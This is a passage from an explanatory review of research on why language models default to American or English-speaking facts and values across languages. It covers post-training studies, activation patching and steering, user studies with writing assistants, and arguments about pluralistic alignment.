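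These comparisons can't show which part of post-training caused the shift. One possible cause was the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. Ryan and colleagues tested the reward model used to train a chat model called Starling on 554 Reddit questions about countries. Its ranking of countries closely matched Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But Starling itself didn't reproduce that ranking, and its answers about countries resembled those of other models built on Mistral. A bias in the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to the model trained with it, at least on subjects that the training prompts seldom cover.

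For a controlled test, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models themselves. They repeatedly stopped to ask 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. In supervised fine-tuning, the phase of post-training that uses example conversations, the choice of examples quickly changed the opinions a model expressed:

- With WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, a Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. It reached this level in the first 9 percent of training.
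- With Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by only 1 point, while answers in favour of immigration rose by 15.

The examples leaned the same way. About 72 percent of the relevant WildChat items were neutral, and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so a model can pick up political stances from data nobody chose for its politics. It can also pick them up from an older model, since GPT-3.5 wrote the WildChat answers.

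In the next phase, models are trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With standard datasets, most of the resulting changes in values were small, apparently because the two answers in a pair differed more in style than in opinion. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that large changes are rare, which is a little too strong, because support for climate action rose by 20 points with one common algorithm and by 27 with another. When the team wrote pairs with opposite opinions and marked the supportive answer as better, an algorithm called DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. Another algorithm, PPO, left that support unchanged because it penalises a model for moving away from where it started.

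These experiments show that post-training can cause a model to take a stance. They were in English, so they don't show whether a model that learns a stance from English examples also takes it when asked in Arabic. The effect of post-training isn't limited to values, since it also made American answers to LocQA's factual questions more common.

### When a model can no longer argue the other side

A model with firm views could still adopt others on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested how this ability changes as training continues. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism to collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

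The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question. They also gradually lost the ability to answer from the other side when told to, and to identify which answer expressed the other view. By the end of training, Llama could hardly do either. A little extra training on identifying the views brought both abilities back to over 90 percent, and the model still mostly answered from the trained side by default.

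A formula used for reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how a slight lean can become a nearly fixed answer. Training raises the probability of answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off between the two gives:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a base model is equally likely to answer "independence" or "obedience", and the reward is 0.1 higher for "independence" because slightly more human judges preferred it. With β = 10, the odds for "independence" become e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. With β = 50, they become e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and the model almost never answers "obedience".

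This could help explain why GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to American values even when the prompt named China. The match is imperfect, though. GPT-5.4 could forecast local views that it didn't fully adopt in role play, whereas a model in the experiment that failed to adopt a view usually failed to recognise it too. The experiment's training was also deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training combines many aims.

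A developer may want a narrow default. Dierking and colleagues point out that post-training exists to make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. A company might, for example, want a model to give the same answer about domestic violence in every language, but it would have less reason to want a model that can't explain views other than its default.

### The pumpkin test

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". When asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most pumpkins there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to introduce the "explicit–implicit localization gap". Japanese people learning English often make the reverse mistake, saying that pumpkins are green but giving the right colour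 when asked about America.

The experiment varied the language of the prompt and whether it named a country:

| | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | "In which city do I most likely live?" | "I live in Turkey. In which city do I most likely live?" |
| **Turkish** | The same question in Turkish | The same two sentences in Turkish |

The team repeated this for Russian, French and Bengali with seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The questions covered first names, cities, and local customs and laws. Each had two options, typically one local and one American, such as Istanbul and Chicago. The team tried both orders of the options and averaged the results. They defined the gap as:

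gap = share of local answers (English, country named) − share of local answers (local language, no country named)

The gap is how much more often a model chose the local option when asked in English with the country named than when asked in the local language with no country named. For example, a model that chose it 90 percent of the time in English with Turkey named and 60 percent in Turkish with no country named would have a gap of 30 percentage points. The gap was usually above 10 points, and it reached 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali, even though Aya's developers built it to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. In Gemma 2, the gap was 35 points with 9 billion weights and 22 with 27 billion, and in Llama 3.1 it was 37 with 8 billion and 20 with 70 billion.

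The formula compares opposite corners of the grid, so both the language and the country clue change. If the model's Bengali were poor, the gap would widen even if it had correctly guessed where the user lived. Caution can also widen the gap. With no cultural context, GPT-4o refused to answer 64 percent of the city questions, which is reasonable when an unknown user asks where they live.

The detailed results for Gemma 2 9B also suggest a weaker American default than the pumpkin example implies. With no country named, the model chose the American option 60 percent of the time in English and the local option 55 to 62 percent of the time in the other four languages. Guessing would give about 50 percent, and a strong American default would have pushed the rate in those four languages well below that. When the country was named, the model chose the local option 86 to 91 percent of the time in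 all five languages. Without a named country, it seems to have had little information about where the user was.

A single local word at the start of the prompt, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, greatly narrowed the gap. People who mention such details in conversation may therefore see less of the English default than single-question tests suggest.

### Moving a country clue from one prompt to another

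To find out where a model uses these clues, Veselovsky and colleagues looked inside Gemma 2 9B. A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers, called a vector, for every piece of the text, and the next layer adjusts those numbers. *Activation patching* copies a vector from one prompt into another to see what information it carries:

1. The researchers give the model an English prompt, "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey", to which it answers 1.
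2. They give it the same prompt in Russian, with the options labelled A and B, and save the vector for the last piece of text after a chosen layer.
3. They run the English prompt again and replace its vector at the same layer with the saved Russian one.
4. They let the remaining layers finish and record the answer.

The labels in the model's answers show what the vector contained. When the researchers copied the vector at an early layer, the model still tended to answer 1, because later layers overwrote the change. Copying it at a late layer made the model answer with a letter, so the vector already held the finished answer to the Russian prompt. Copying it between about layers 23 and 30 made the model more likely to answer 2, the English prompt's label for Sergey, so the vector at that point carried the Russian setting but not a finished answer.

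The same layers mattered when the two prompts differed only in a sentence that named the country. The effect was stronger than when the prompts differed only in language, which fits the finding that language is a weaker clue for models. Because the researchers changed only one vector, they could be sure that this change caused the different answer.

They then tried to supply the clue without adding any words. A *steering vector* is the difference between a model's average vector for prompts with some feature and its average vector for prompts without it. Here the feature was a sentence such as "I live in Turkey":

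v = average vector with the country named − average vector without it

new vector = old vector + α × v

The number α sets the strength of the push. As a toy example with vectors of just two numbers, suppose the averages are (2, 5) with the country named and (1, 3) without. Then v = (1, 2), and steering with α = 2 adds (2, 4) to the vector as the model writes its answer. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer:

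| Questions | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Customs and laws written by another model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 75% | 77% | 86% |

A vector made only from questions about names raised the score on cities from 43 to 67 percent, so it captured more than names. The team also averaged the vectors for the other countries and applied the result to Turkish prompts, which raised the share of local answers from 56 to 68 percent. The improvement was similar when every option came from a different country, which suggests that the averaged vector did more than steer the model away from the American option.

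Steering worked best on names and cities and barely improved results on CulturalBench, the set closest to norms. The experiment is strong evidence that models have local facts they don't use. It provides little evidence about values, because it didn't test the model's views on matters such as obedience or abortion, and a vector that changes George to Sergey might not change those views at all.

### What naming the country costs

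Naming the country produced the most local answers, but it also made longer texts more alike. The team gave the models 24 writing tasks, such as a recipe for a local dish or a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 versions of each. When the country was named, the average similarity between versions rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, also found the texts more stereotypical. For Gemma's Turkish texts, the stereotype score was almost zero with no country named, 0.22 with Turkey named and 0.10 with steering. Steering produced lower scores than naming the country in every language except French, where steering scored 0.27 and naming the country scored 0.19. Nobody from the countries concerned judged the texts.

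Some of the steered answers were about the wrong country. When asked in English for a traditional dance, the model steered towards Turkey described the dabke and placed it in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When steered towards Bangladesh, it chose Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in southern India. The vectors seem to have pushed the model towards a broad region, and an answer can avoid America and still be wrong for the user.

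### Do models work in English internally?

If a model turned every question into English before answering, an English default would be unsurprising. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, which was trained heavily on English, does this. They used the *logit lens*, which converts a vector from a middle layer into a word as if it had come from the last layer. When Llama 2 had to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers produced the English "flower", and the Chinese word replaced it only near the last layer.

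Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama's middle layers represent concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English than to other languages. They don't conclude that Llama translates everything into English.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended the test to whole sentences. When the models wrote in Mandarin, English equivalents appeared in earlier layers for 71 percent of words in Gemma 2, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama 3.1 and 41 percent in Aya 23. Mandarin suits this test because its words can't be confused with English words of the same spelling. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the". Aya 23 had the lowest figure and the most multilingual training, which is consistent with the mix of training languages mattering, but the models also differ in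 size and design.

Steering experiments gave stronger evidence. Schut and colleagues tried to make a model write in French or Dutch about a given topic, such as animals, and found that vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from French or Dutch ones. The English-leaning representations therefore influence what a model writes.

Other studies emphasise what languages share within a model. In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it uses the same internal features for smallness and opposites in all three. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that a shared space forms in the middle layers regardless of how much of the training data is English. Languages can therefore share representations without a high proportion of English in the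 data, although that proportion may affect how close the representations are to English.

A model can represent a concept similarly across languages but link it to different local facts. For example, it can represent "public holiday" in much the same way in English and Arabic and still connect it to Eid when the question is in Arabic. The models that Wang and Suresh tested hardly ever relied on American rules in Chinese, so any internal lean towards English usually didn't determine which country's rules they gave.

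Direct evidence on values is scarce. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on two languages with a fixed recipe and examines word pairs such as obedience and autonomy. It reports that bilingual pretraining leaves language-dependent effects in a model's representations. But where a model places "obedience" relative to "autonomy" is only indirect evidence of what it would tell a parent.

### Training that carries knowledge between languages

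Developers want a model that learned chemistry in English to be able to explain it in Korean, so they train it to treat the languages alike. The same training could teach it to give 911 as the emergency number in every language. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured both effects in six languages, using the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. It used academic questions whose answers are the same everywhere, and BLEND's questions about daily life with the country's name removed.

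Researchers compared four methods. The first trained the model on English conversations translated into the other languages. The second added training that gave a sentence and its translation similar vectors in the middle layers. The third trained the model to prefer a reply in the language of the question to the same reply in English. The fourth steered the model towards English without further training.

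On average, all four methods improved the academic answers and worsened the local ones. The method with similar vectors had the largest academic gain, 2.3 percentage points. The method that taught the model to prefer replies in the user's language gained 1.9 points on academic questions but lost the most on local ones, 3.4 points. All three kinds of training also made the model choose British or American answers more often in other languages.

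The content of the translated conversations could be partly responsible, since the questions and answers reflect English speakers' assumptions. But of the two methods that used only these conversations, the one that also taught a preference between languages did more damage, so the training method matters as well as the text.

The team also tested whether the model had lost the local facts or just stopped using them. After training on translated conversations, it answered 46.9 percent of the local questions correctly. A steering vector for local context raised this to 48.1 percent, while one for English lowered it to 46.5 percent. The changes are small, but they show that moving a model's representations towards English can by itself reduce correct answers to local questions.

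Steering towards English at layer 20 and towards local context at layer 28 improved both kinds of answer, though the models still chose British and American answers more often than before training. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural detail is permanently lost, but the result doesn't establish this, because a single steering vector is a crude way to retrieve a fact and a prompt that names the country might recover more.

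Transfer training might spread one set of opinions across languages in the same way, but this is a guess because the study included no questions about values.

### Local data as a remedy

Sahu and colleagues tested a simple way to add local content to post-training data. They gave Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with about 3 billion weights, extra training on only the cultural examples from a large instruction dataset. Accuracy on social norms rose by only 0.2 points, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points on everyday local facts and by 5 points on mathematics. Most of the examples were translations of English prompts into 66 other languages, so they added little text written by local people.

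Labelling the training data worked better for norms. The team trained the base version of Tiny Aya on the full dataset, with labels for features such as the place and the type of cultural content. Compared with training on the same data without labels, accuracy on norms rose from 65.4 to 73.4, while accuracy on local facts fell by 1 point. The gain came without adding new data, although the paper's subtitle is "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Models may do poorly on norms partly because they don't connect training text with the place it describes.

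Local speakers can also write the data. About 68 percent of the prompts in the Aya Dataset, which speakers of many languages wrote, have cultural content, compared with 12 percent in the standard instruction dataset. For Urdu, *Pak3H* (2026) used native speakers to sort the examples, adapt them to local culture and edit the wording. This costs far more than machine translation, and someone still has to choose which speakers write the examples, since Urdu speakers in Karachi and Delhi may disagree about what is appropriate.

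Regional models have done better at local knowledge than at predicting local opinion. However, the regional models tested on opinion were small, so regional training might still help with values.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) presents a method for steering the values a model expresses. It notes that most data about values is in English and reflects Western concepts. To extend the method to other languages, the paper uses a model to extract 10,000 passages about values per language from web text. This shows that such text exists in other languages, but not that a model steered with it would match their speakers' opinions.

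Dierking and colleagues' method lets the developer set a target mix of views, such as 60 percent of answers on one side and 40 percent on the other, and penalises the model for straying from it. In two early trials with a Llama 3 model, the mix moved closer to the target while training still rewarded something else. The method could in principle use survey percentages as targets, but a varied mix of answers doesn't ensure that each user gets one that suits them.

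### Which explanations have causal evidence

| Explanation | Facts | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English text | Correlation only for the contrast with values | Correlation only |
| Views set in post-training | Comparison of models before and after post-training | Controlled training, in English only |
| Representations that lean towards English | Patching and steering change local answers | No direct test |
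| Training for transfer between languages | Controlled training lowers accuracy on local questions | No direct test |

The strongest causal evidence links a model's values to post-training, and the local facts it gives unprompted to transfer training and internal representations. The two sets of experiments hardly overlap, so none directly explains why naming a country corrects facts better than values. A better test would be to train a model in English to favour one side of a disagreement about values and to give American answers to factual questions, then ask it about both in Arabic, with and without naming a country.

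## Studies of people who write and decide with these models

An English default affects people only if they accept what a model gives them. They can delete Thanksgiving from a list of Egyptian holidays, or ignore advice to put independence first. The most direct studies of this choice use writing assistants, because researchers can count how many of the model's words a person keeps.

### Pizza, Christmas and an email to the boss

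In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and kept only those who had always lived in the same country. Twenty-four Indians and 29 Americans wrote unaided. The other 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could press a key to accept them.

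The tasks ran from visible parts of a culture to its values:

- a favourite food, and why;
- a favourite celebrity or public figure, and why;
- a favourite festival or holiday, and how the writer celebrates it;
- an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave, which was meant to bring out values.

For Indian participants, the first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first celebrity it suggested was almost always Western and never the person the participant ended up writing about.

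Most Indian participants ignored these suggestions. Five of the 36 who saw them wrote about Christmas (14 percent), as did three of the 24 who wrote unaided (13 percent). Three of those who saw suggestions chose sushi, which nobody chose unaided. Agarwal and colleagues report that the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54 to 44 percent, but the second figure seems to be a mistake. Their list shows that 23 of the 36 participants chose Indian public figures, naming 16 different people, so the share rose to 64 percent. The groups are too small for these changes to mean much. GPT-4o clearly had a Western default, but there is little sign that it changed what Indians chose to write about.

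Using the model may have changed how participants wrote. In the paper's examples, an unaided essay on Diwali describes worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while an aided one ends with gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". An unaided essay on biryani explains that the Malabar recipe uses nutmeg, while an aided one praises the dish's "rich flavors". The contrast is less clear than the paper suggests, because it lists firecrackers among the details that disappeared from aided essays, but the aided Diwali essay mentions fireworks.

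### How similar the essays became

The team measured similarity much as Wu and Piper did for morals, by turning each essay into a list of numbers. They then compared essays on the same topic:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. For example, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, while two identical lists score 1.

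The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 when both writers worked unaided and 0.54 when both had suggestions. Essays from the same country also became more alike. To find out which group's writing had shifted towards the other's, the team compared aided essays from one country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays closer to unaided Indian ones by 0.12.

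This suggests that Indians moved further, but they also used more of the suggested text, which made up 53 percent of their essays and 42 percent of the Americans'. The statistical tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays, so the gap between 0.22 and 0.12 is less certain than it looks.

In another test, the team trained a simple program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text:

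| Texts | Correct guesses, unaided | Correct guesses, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Email to the boss only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Always guessing the larger group would be right about 55 percent of the time, so the program could barely tell the aided emails apart. The effect therefore seems stronger for the task about values than for the concrete tasks, although the paper gives no separate figures for food, celebrities or festivals.

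That doesn't mean the Indians' values became more American. The most common suggestions for the email were stock phrases such as "finds you well". An email about leave contains fewer clues than an essay about Diwali, so once everyone uses the same phrases, the program has few other clues to use. The team did not measure, for instance, whether the Indian emails became less deferential.

Suggestions saved Indians and Americans about the same amount of time. Indians' average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds (35 percent) and Americans' from 232 to 161 (30 percent), a difference in savings that could be due to chance. The paper concludes that Americans benefited more because it divides writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Indians accepted 25 percent of suggestions and Americans 19 percent, which lowers the Indians' score even if they wrote just as fast. Indians did change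 suggestions slightly more often, editing at least one in 64 percent of tasks, against 59 percent for Americans.

### Polite drafts and direct ones

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) used newer models in an experiment on work emails. They had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. The employees wrote the first email unaided. For the other two, they could start from a draft. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect, with more apologies and polite forms. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the candidate drafts.

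The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Unaided, the Japanese used more of them than the Americans. The drafts changed this a great deal when they clashed with the writer's usual style:

| Writers | Change with the direct draft | Change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| Americans | −0.5 | +4.9 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with a writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people kept nearly everything. Between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If a writer's own style has b markers per 100 words, the draft has d, and the writer keeps a share k of the draft and writes the rest in their own style, then:

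change = k × (d − b)

With b = 8, d = 4 and k = 0.9, the change is −3.6. A draft close to the writer's own style produces almost no change, even if the writer keeps just as much of it. So a larger change doesn't mean that the writers were more open to the unfamiliar style. The Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft (87 percent) than of the indirect one (90 percent).

The experiment shows how readily people send a draft in someone else's style, but it doesn't show that ordinary assistants push Japanese users toward American manners. The researchers picked the pairs of drafts that differed most. All three models wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than in English, so an ordinary Japanese draft might clash less. The sample also leaves out the 36 percent of American participants and 3 percent of Japanese participants who didn't use both drafts.

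### Do users' own values change?

People can write a polite email without believing in hierarchy, so to show that a model changes values across cultures, researchers would have to measure people's opinions in several countries before and after they use it. No published experiment seems to have done this with a model's default behaviour.

One study did show people a model's stated values. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the Indian and American writing experiment with 149 new participants, again with GPT-4o. Suggestions again made up more of the Indians' texts (44 percent) than of the Americans' (18 percent). Before writing, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions. Suggestions made up 24 percent of the text in the group that saw the chart before doing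 anything else, and 36 percent in the group that saw no chart. Two other versions, in which people first answered the questions themselves, had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so people were probably reacting to the idea that the model had values rather than to any slant in its text. Each participant answered the values questions only once, so the study can't show whether anyone's values changed.

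Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values repeatedly, but only in American adults. Their 200 participants gave advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second, most discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The models had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. A control group read a fixed AI-written summary of the dilemma instead.

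After each dilemma, participants rated how much descriptions of people resembled them, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted the average for social values (such as tradition and care for others) from the average for personal ones (such as success and independence). After the conversations, this score rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the control group. After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without a model, the difference between the groups disappeared.

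The shift is in the direction expected if models favour the individual over the family, but it can't show that people in Egypt or India would move toward American values. Talking to a model took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent thinking about the dilemma.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts a participant had rated above the midpoint, and for strictness about those rated below it. Average ratings for the first group of acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings for the second group rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7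 two weeks later. Neutral conversations about other subjects did not change the ratings.

When people rate something twice, extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle, and the chatbot pushed them in the same direction. The average for the neutral conversations could hide this drift, because high ratings falling and low ratings rising would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. But their chatbot was instructed to change people's minds, and an assistant that is merely biased might have a much weaker effect or none.

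### What people ask in practice

How much this cultural dominance matters depends on what people use chatbots for. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, from December 2022 to February 2026. In each country, between 55 and 64 percent of the conversations were personal rather than for work or study. Religious questions were a prominent topic in Nigeria and Pakistan. The study doesn't count questions about customs or morals separately, but some of its examples involve both. One Indian user described a long-distance relationship and asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India.

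Many of these users write about their lives in English. In India, 69 percent of the conversations that the researchers' software classed as expressing feelings or personal reflections were in English, compared with 89 percent of those that gave the model a task. In Pakistan, the figures were 74 and 87 percent. These figures are rough because the software often labelled ordinary requests as expressive and can misidentify Hindi or Urdu written in Latin letters. The participants did paid online work and mostly knew English well, so other people in these countries probably use English less.

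A test in Hindi or Urdu misses much of what these users do. A more relevant test is a question in English from someone outside the United States, and Wang and Suresh found American rules most often with such questions. Mentioning India, as that user did, should help. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found that conversations about Australia often involve its laws, regulators and public services, for which an American answer could be useless. They analysed the questions people asked, not whether the answers suited Australia.

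### What users notice

A wrong holiday seems less harmful than a consistent cultural bias in advice, because users can spot the holiday and correct it, as the Indian writers did when they ignored the suggestion of Christmas and kept typing. But people also notice some unsuitable advice. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes workshops in which ChatGPT suggested lying under a tree to ease menstrual pain, which seemed inappropriate where women lack private outdoor space and norms of modesty apply. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) gives the example of a Korean user who felt that ChatGPT's unexpectedly informal speech had changed their relationship with it.

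In each of these cases, the user already knew what was normal locally. A newcomer to Lagos may not notice when a model gives the wrong driving age, but can look it up or will find out at the licensing office.

Users can't detect a lean in advice from a single answer, because each answer may be reasonable on its own. Suppose that local advisers would tell 40 percent of young adults in some situation to move out of their parents' home, and a chatbot would tell 60 percent. A researcher would need about 50 answers to distinguish the two rates reliably.

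It is therefore reasonable to infer that such a lean would be hard to notice. The idea that it gradually changes what people outside the English-speaking world value is still conjecture, since no study seems to have followed such users for long enough to find out. The lean may also vary between products. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that, with the user's country already stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

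## Arguments about what the right answer would be

A model that gives a user in Cairo the American emergency number is wrong by any standard, but whether it is also wrong to give that user a liberal opinion about obedience or homosexuality depends on how models should handle questions about social values.

The Egyptian government decides which days are public holidays. It hasn't made Thanksgiving one, so Thanksgiving isn't a public holiday in Egypt, whatever most Egyptians think. Similarly, if most Egyptians misremembered the emergency number, a model should still give the one that works.

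No authority settles questions about values the way one can settle questions about local facts, so studies use the average local opinion as the target. But a majority's belief that something is wrong doesn't make it wrong, unless one accepts moral relativism, the view that what is right in a society is whatever its members generally believe to be right. A common objection to relativism is that it makes every reformer mistaken by definition until enough people change their minds.

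Researchers can care about local opinion without being relativists. They can argue that a foreign company has no right to spread its own views, or that advice has to work where the person lives. Wang and colleagues warn that cultural dominance could reduce cultural diversity and increase inequality, and they call the survey results "a reference rather than an absolute standard". Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a closer match with local opinion is better.

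### "Homosexuality is never justifiable"

The results for this statement in the 2023 experiment, on its five-point scale, show what is at stake:

| Language | Human reference | ChatGPT | Steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Disagree (2) | Strongly disagree (1) | 1 |
| Chinese | Neutral (3) | Strongly disagree (1) | 2 |
| Arabic | Agree (4) | Strongly disagree (1) | 3 |

The Arabic answer is the worst of the three by the study's standard. But to match the reference, ChatGPT would have had to tell Arabic speakers, some of whom are gay, that homosexuality is never justifiable, and tell a bilingual user the opposite in English.

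The word "never" makes this an extreme claim. Someone who thinks homosexuality is usually wrong but sometimes excusable should disagree with it, so "disagree" covers everything from mild disapproval to full acceptance. People who agree don't necessarily want homosexuality to be a crime.

### Matching local opinion

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can respect a variety of views. One is *distributional pluralism*, in which the model's answers, taken together, match those of a target population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists GlobalOpinionQA as a test of distributional pluralism.

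A model can match a population's average answer without matching the distribution of its answers. In an invented example, 50 percent of a population strongly agree with a statement, 20 percent agree, 10 percent are neutral, 10 percent disagree and 10 percent strongly disagree. The average is 3.9 on a five-point scale, so a model that copied it would always answer "agree", which only 20 percent chose, and would never give the view of the 20 percent who disagree or strongly disagree.

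A model that matched the whole distribution of answers would disagree one time in five. This represents the dissenters overall, but each user still gets a single answer, picked at random. A teenager who is afraid to come out and a parent who wonders how to react could each get either answer. This makes sense for a researcher who wants a thousand simulated survey answers, but not for a person who wants advice.

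The best argument for following local opinion is that a model has to have some default, and the people who live with a society's norms have a better claim to shape them than a company abroad. But a survey records only what people are willing to tell an interviewer, and where homosexuality is a crime, some people who accept it will not say so. The reference answers also date from 2017 to 2020, and a model that kept repeating them could help preserve a majority view after people had begun to abandon it.

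### Presenting the range of reasonable views

Sorensen and colleagues' second option is *Overton pluralism*, named after the Overton window, the range of views that people in a society treat as acceptable in public debate. For a question *x*, let *W*(*x*) be the set of all reasonable answers in the window. A model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if:

M(x) = W(x)

The model can present several answers in one response. If asked in Arabic about homosexuality, it might describe the traditional religious condemnation, the view that homosexuality is sinful but that the state should leave people alone, and the view that there is nothing wrong with it. Sorensen and colleagues argue that any single answer may reflect an arbitrary or biased choice, and that seeing several answers encourages people to deliberate.

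Such a response couldn't have received credit in the 2023 experiment, because the prompt required the model to choose only one option. Multiple-choice surveys in general penalise such responses.

Developers may already be moving models toward giving a range of views without intending to, since long answers tend to include several perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues say this needs more study. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give a range of views, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

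It is hard to decide which views count as reasonable, because the range of acceptable views varies by place. In Sweden, many people would consider the view that homosexuality is "never justifiable" outside acceptable debate, while in Saudi Arabia the unacceptable view would be that there is nothing wrong with it. If the developer uses the local range, the model again leaves out local dissenters. A worldwide range would include views that many users find abhorrent, and the developer's own range could bring back the English default less obviously. A list of positions is also not much help to a frightened teenager.

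### Adapting to the individual

A devout Egyptian and a secular one may want different advice, though they write in the same dialect. Wedgwood and colleagues ask whether merely speaking a language implies anything about a person's values, and for an individual it implies very little. Instead of inferring values from language, a model could adapt to the user. This is a case of Sorensen and colleagues' third option, *steerable pluralism*, in which a model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when directed to. The term also covers adapting a model to a culture, which can conflict with adapting it to a person.

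Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested how well models do this from a short profile. They took 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey and gave seven models 55 of its questions, in English. The models answered under three conditions:

- with no information about the person;
- with a profile that gave the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status;
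- after an invented conversation about careers or investments, in which another model had played that person.

The researchers measured the match as the correlation between a model's answers and the person's own. To detect stereotyping, they checked whether the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the median answers of the person's demographic group. Another real person from the same group would be closer to the median about half the time.

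| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Match, conversation | Closer to group than the person, profile | Closer to group than the person, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
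| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

(The conversation figures average the two subjects.)

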